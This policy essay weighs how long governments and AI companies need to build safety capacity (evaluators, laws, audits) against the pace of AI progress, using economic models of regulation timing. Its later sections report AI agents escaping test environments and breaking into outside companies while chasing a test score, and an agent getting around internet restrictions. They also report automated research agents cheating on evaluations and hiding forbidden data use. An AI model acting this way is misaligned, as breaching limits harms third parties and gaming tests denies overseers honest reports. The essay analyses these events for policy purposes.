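The two figures measure different things. Anthropic redeployed engineers who already knew its systems, had access to them and were on its payroll. It had taken years to build that capacity, and redeploying it meant giving up whatever the engineers would otherwise have made. A government without engineers of its own cannot do the same.

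Developers can also gain time by slowing down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Six weeks is long enough to run more tests and fix known faults, but not to hire and train a new team.

### Set against the pace of AI

METR, a research organisation in California, measures AI progress by task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon has been doubling about every four months. The table shows how many doublings would fit into each lead time at that pace:

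| Capacity | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lead time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers | August 2026 | New work begins | Weeks | Under 1 |
| UK institute, first tests before release | Chair arrives, June 2023 | By February 2024 | 8 months | 2 |
| UK institute, first published results | June 2023 | May 2024 | 11 months | 3 |
| US institute, first published test | Launch, November 2023 | November 2024 | 12 months | 3 |
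| Illinois audits | Signed, July 2026 | 2028 | 17 months or more | 4 or more |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, June 2025 | Takes effect, January 2027 | 18 months | 5 |
| UK institute, 100 technical staff | June 2023 | By June 2026 | 3 years | 9 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Proposed, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5¼ years | 16 |
| EU high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6½ years | 20 |
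| A cyber expert | Starts work | Ten years' experience | 10 years | 30 |

The bottom rows aren't forecasts, because twenty doublings would make the horizon a million times longer and nobody has evidence that the trend could last that long. The pace was also slower in the past. On METR's figures, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would have doubled about nine times instead of 16 during the wait for the Commission's powers.

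Recent measurements are uncertain too. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. Estimates of the pace also vary with the tasks chosen. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the length of some cyber tasks models can complete is doubling every eight months. At that pace, there would be between one and two doublings in the eleven months before the British institute published its first results.

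A model does not become more dangerous in proportion to its horizon, and capacity does not have to be rebuilt with every doubling. The British institute has kept using its staff and much of its software from one generation of models to the next. In 2024 it released that software, a testing platform called Inspect, for free, which should shorten the work for any institute that starts later. The tests become outdated fastest, because evaluators cannot use a test that every new model passes to tell those models apart.

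The institutes can probably keep up with this pace once they exist, provided they keep their staff and access. Laws are more likely to fall behind, because lawmakers fix the details years before anyone applies them. If a law proposed in December 2026 took as long to agree as the AI Act did, it would pass in March 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

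In the letter that Burnham quoted to Parliament in November, staff at the British institute wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. More evaluators would find problems sooner, but they would not develop the missing techniques.

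### Which lags could be shorter

The American centre is the clearest example of low priority lengthening a lead time. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger centre, whose facilities would include secure computing, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even with nothing spent on running costs, setting it up would take 15 to 28 years at $10 million a year, compared with one and a half to three years at $100 million a year.

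The Federation is arguing for the larger centre, so its estimate may be too high, and some other figures for the current budget are higher, such as the $15 million given by IFP, a think tank in Washington. But even at that budget, covering half the set-up cost would take at least five years. An increase in funding has been delayed for a non-technical reason. FedScoop reported that in July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could say exactly how much the centre would need.

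Legal delays come partly from useful work and partly from political choices. Europeans spent 39 months agreeing the AI Act. Some of that time went on settling real disagreements between governments and hearing from those whom the law would affect, and rushing that work can produce bad rules. The 24 months that companies were given to prepare and the extra 16 months that followed were political choices, though the case for the extra months would have been much weaker if the standards had arrived on time. New York's experience suggests that a narrow law takes about a year and a half to go from passage to taking effect, and much of that is a waiting period whose length lawmakers choose.

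Technical lags are harder to shorten. They include the time needed to invent ways of checking secret training runs, to protect model weights from state hackers, and perhaps to find the safety techniques that the British institute says are missing. More money helps, but only until the remaining steps have to be done one after another. AI systems may speed up some of the research, though they are also speeding up the development of new models.

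In the short run, extra money shortens training less than it shortens other delays. An employer can recruit experts from elsewhere within months, as the British institute did, but the total number of experts grows only when new people finish training. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2031, whatever governments spend in the meantime.

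## Whether lags justify building AI safety capacity before a warning

A government that waits for clear evidence of danger from AI may then need a year to hire evaluators and several more to pass a law. In the simplest investment model, a long lag does not reduce the value of waiting, so the delay alone does not justify starting before a warning. A lag does strengthen the case for starting early if builders can stop midway, if a shortage is far worse than idle capacity, if the work itself yields information, or if warnings come too late. A team of evaluators meets these conditions better than a law that restricts developers.

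### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research by more than 100 experts. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

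Some of Bengio and colleagues' findings bear on timing, though they recommend no policy. Major laws usually take years, which lengthens the time needed to build safety capacity, while the best systems improve from month to month. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Evaluators could therefore miss dangerous abilities, which would shorten the warning.

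Many people inside the AI companies want to prepare early. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 had signed within a day. The blogger thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to control the systems, and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace together.

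The letter argues that society may need "the option to buy time", which is close to how an economist would put it, but it doesn't call for slowing down now. Using the tools would also lengthen the time between a warning and the harm, because development would be slower.

Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao thinks a slowdown is necessary for survival. Both can support the letter because the right to slow down is valuable to anyone who thinks they might need it. The signatories know the companies from the inside, but they are a small and self-selected group. By one count they were about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams.

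### What early builders may regret

Capacity built before the evidence arrives may guard against the wrong threat. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computation to answer each question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. A legislature that waited might have chosen a better measure.

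Capacity built early also goes out of date, and tests go out of date fastest. If a set of tests loses half its value each year, a set built three years before anyone needs it will have only an eighth of its value left by then.

Rules can be hard to undo because companies reorganise their work around them, and because a legislature that spent years agreeing a text may be reluctant to reopen it. International rules are harder still to change because every signatory has to agree. Bengio and colleagues add that international coordination constrains national sovereignty and leaves less room for countries to try different rules and learn from one another.

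Slowing a useful technology also has a high economic cost. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that there is already good evidence that AI raises productivity, while many of the feared harms are still uncertain. He also cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. If the prospect of a stricter law can deter inventors, some of the lost innovation may occur before a government passes the law.

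These objections are strongest against spending that serves one purpose and lasts. Much AI safety capacity is not like that.

### People can change jobs

Governments cannot recover the salaries they pay evaluators, but they can give the evaluators other work. A team hired to test whether models help with cyberattacks can instead test how well agents stay within their limits, or help defend government networks. Anthropic has moved engineers to safety work, which shows that the same skills serve both product development and safety.

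Being able to redirect spending matters most for quick projects, where waiting is otherwise attractive. In the earlier example of a hazard with a 10 per cent chance of being real, planners should wait for a warning before starting protection that takes three months to build. But if they could redirect more than about 36 per cent of the spending if the hazard turned out not to be real, they should start at once.

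Governments can also stop building capacity partway, because they pay for it month by month. The decline of the American centre shows how easily they can stop, but a government that wanted the capacity back would have to recruit again. Models in which a builder can pause for free therefore overstate the gain from starting early, though the option to stop still has some value.

Idle capacity costs little compared with what a shortage could cost. The British institute's £66 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a £66 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much such an institute lowers the risk of a disaster, so this calculation gives only the small reduction planners would have to expect for the spending to be worthwhile.

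A rule that restricts AI can cost much more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a forecast that AI and other automation could add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. If the lower figure held for Britain, a rule that kept AI out of the whole economy for a year would leave output 0.6 per cent lower from then on. In an economy of about £3 trillion, that is £18 billion a year, more than 250 times the institute's budget. Most rules would cost far less, and a duty to report incidents might cost hardly anything. But the more a rule restricts AI, the more a government loses if the threat proves unreal, and so the more it gains by waiting for evidence.

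### What waiting would teach

Waiting is worthwhile only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Economists who have modelled the timing of AI regulation reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about where that evidence comes from.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster strikes at a random date, after which every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk only through the passage of time, and the longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes.

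Let Q_O and Q_N be the output of a sector with the old and the new technology, and d the damage as a multiple of Q_N. In the simplest case, a planner should let the sector switch when

Q_N − Q_O > µλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output today. On the right, µ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The terms in brackets are what a trapped sector would lose forever, where ρ is the discount rate and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

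Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial probability of a disaster at 20 per cent and its average arrival at 20 years. A disaster would trap half the sectors, with damage ranging from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60. Faster growth slows the best rate of adoption because damage in a trapped sector would also grow faster. With a discount rate ρ of 4 per cent and the new technology growing at rate g_N, the faster growth raises the factor 1/(ρ − g_N) from 71 to 500, so lasting damage counts seven times as much.

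These dates depend heavily on how the two technologies compare at the start. They begin equally good, so switching gains nothing at first, and in the slower-growth case even the safest sectors wait about 18 years. If the new technology started 20 per cent better, the safest sectors would switch after about three years and the last sectors after 35 years instead of 43.

Gans replaces learning over time with learning by use. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the harm more likely to come to light before the second. He uses the term "lab learning" for the case where evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses AI.

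Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and does 4 of damage if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which the planner should adopt AI fully at once:

| How the planner learns about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 25% |
| Lab tests, which detect real harm half the time | 25% | 19% |
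| Only by using AI | 39% | 15%, with partial adoption up to 29% |

(The figures come from solving Gans's equations directly. A wrong sign in his conference version would turn the 39 per cent into 61. His rule for irreversible adoption would turn the 29 into 33, because it doesn't compare partial adoption with adopting nothing.)

If people can learn only by using AI and can withdraw it later, the planner should accept an expected loss now to gain the information. If they cannot withdraw it, she should adopt it more slowly than if she expected to learn nothing, unless she is so pessimistic that, expecting to learn nothing, she would not adopt it at all.

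The row that applies depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, by Gans in Economic Policy, argues that the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. But Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as those of the internet. Learning by use would be a terrible way to find out whether AI can cause a catastrophe, because the evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

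Neither model includes the time a regulator needs to build capacity. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can restrict any sector's use of the technology from the first day. Companies adopt it too fast because they ignore part of the damage they might do to others, and a government without the legal powers and expertise to restrict them could not prevent this. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman propose is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some such policy is always better than leaving companies alone, but a regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous before it can design one.

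Both models therefore support building expertise early, though they differ on adoption. In the table, raising the share of harm that lab tests detect from a half to nine-tenths lowers the cutoff for irreversible adoption from 19 to 16 per cent, because better testing makes waiting more informative. Good evaluators should likewise increase the value of waiting before passing a law that is hard to repeal, because the legislature will know more when it decides.

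Expertise can also make faster adoption safe. Acemoglu and Lensman say that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the best choice. In Gans's model, the capacity to limit harm is insurance. Reducing the damage from 4 to 3 in the example raises the cutoff for reversible adoption from 39 to 49 per cent.

### How the warning of July 2026 worked

Events in 2026 show how much notice an AI warning might give, although one year is thin evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July,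 and on 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The victims had no warning, so the attack can serve only as a warning of something worse.

Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Companies with the best-equipped audits in the industry had thus missed the problem, which counts against relying on warnings and against assuming that more evaluators would have provided one.

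The responses that followed drew on very different kinds of capacity:

| Date in 2026 | Response | What made it possible | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some training | Control over its own training runs | Stronger safeguards for its agents |
| August | Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to safety and security | Skilled staff on its payroll | Reliable tests for the most worrying behaviour |
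| 26 August | METR publishes an independent investigation | Experienced researchers | Findings in time to affect the attack |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Company boards and existing controls | Outside auditors and legal force |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays the next stage of its latest model by six weeks | Control over its own schedule | A way to make rivals wait too |

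OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused again after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. A company can pause within days because it needs nobody's permission. It can resume just as quickly, and it falls behind its competitors while it is paused.

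Anthropic also added tests aimed at the behaviour behind its incidents, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. It could add them quickly because its auditors already had tools and access to the models. The company still considers it hard to reliably identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

Joint action came more slowly. The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the auditing had not yet begun. The letter's signatories had asked for tools to slow several companies at once, but those tools still did not exist.

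Laws took even longer. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind what they called the country's three strongest state AI safety laws described the incidents as a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development. New York's RAISE Act was still not in force. If legislators had waited for the July attack and then passed the same act at once, it would have taken effect in early 2028.

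If a worse incident had followed in August, only the companies' own controls would have been ready. Governments instead had months to respond, and they used them mostly to agree on promises. The letter's signatories wanted to start on the tools first because a long warning does little for a government that has nothing ready to build.

### If AI does the safety research

The case for an early start is weaker if AI systems will soon do the work much faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. It followed Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones.

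For each fault, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then tried again, using its own results and those of the other agents. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests and threw out any that damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one test hidden to check that the agents had fixed the fault rather than just learned to pass the public tests.

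The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. They also improved scores on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. Their computing cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

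The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

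A second experiment is closer to real development. Agents built on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its safety training. In 60 hours they closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

The agents shorten only part of the building time. They needed a reliable test for every fault, and people had spent years developing those tests. Anthropic's audits had no adequate test for the misbehaviour behind its 2026 incidents, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs, for example by building training data that imitated the test or by hiding that they had used forbidden data. A monitoring model caught them, but Anthropic warns that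 monitoring may not work with future models.

Even if AI sped up research, hiring, legislation and agreements between countries would take almost as long as before. If AI eliminated the one year of research in a three-year project, the mark-up in the warning example would rise only from 1.3 to about 1.6, compared with 7.8 for protection that takes three months.

AI may also shorten the warning time, and the letter's signatories are worried about the pace of AI research. The choice between starting now and waiting depends on the ratio of building time to warning time, so automation strengthens the case for waiting only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up AI development. The August study does not show whether it does, because nobody ran the same kind of experiment on improving capabilities.

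Even if automation favours safety work, governments and companies will need people who can build the tests and judge the results. The prospect of automated research is a reason to work on measuring faults sooner and to delay hiring people to search for training methods.

### Preparing a rule without imposing it

Binding rules take the longest to put in place and do the most harm if they prove mistaken. One solution is to do the slow work early and impose the restrictions only if a warning comes. A government can draft a law, decide who may order developers to stop, test ways of checking that they have stopped, and agree a procedure with other countries. This is the same plan as buying the land and permits for a flood barrier, and it is close to what the letter's signatories want. Before the July attack, Thezvi thought forcing companies to slow down would be premature, partly because the available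 tools were poor, but he already favoured laying the groundwork.

The saving depends on how much the preparation costs. In the investment models, a first stage was worth starting early only if it cost a small fraction of the second. Drafting a law costs almost nothing compared with the restrictions it would impose. Inventing a way to inspect secret training runs may cost much more, though researchers would learn early whether it is possible.

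A power kept in reserve has other drawbacks. Companies may invest less if they expect a government to use it, as the study of implants suggests. A government may also let lobbying decide when to use it, as seems to have happened when the United States blocked two Anthropic models. Setting the conditions for its use in advance makes it harder for lobbying to decide, but those conditions can go out of date, as a threshold for training computation can. An expiry date, like the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, would at least limit how long a mistake lasted.

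Some preparation has no obvious drawback. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, said that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. Competition authorities could say now which safety agreements they would allow. Doing so would take few resources, and companies would be unlikely to get this guidance within weeks of a warning.
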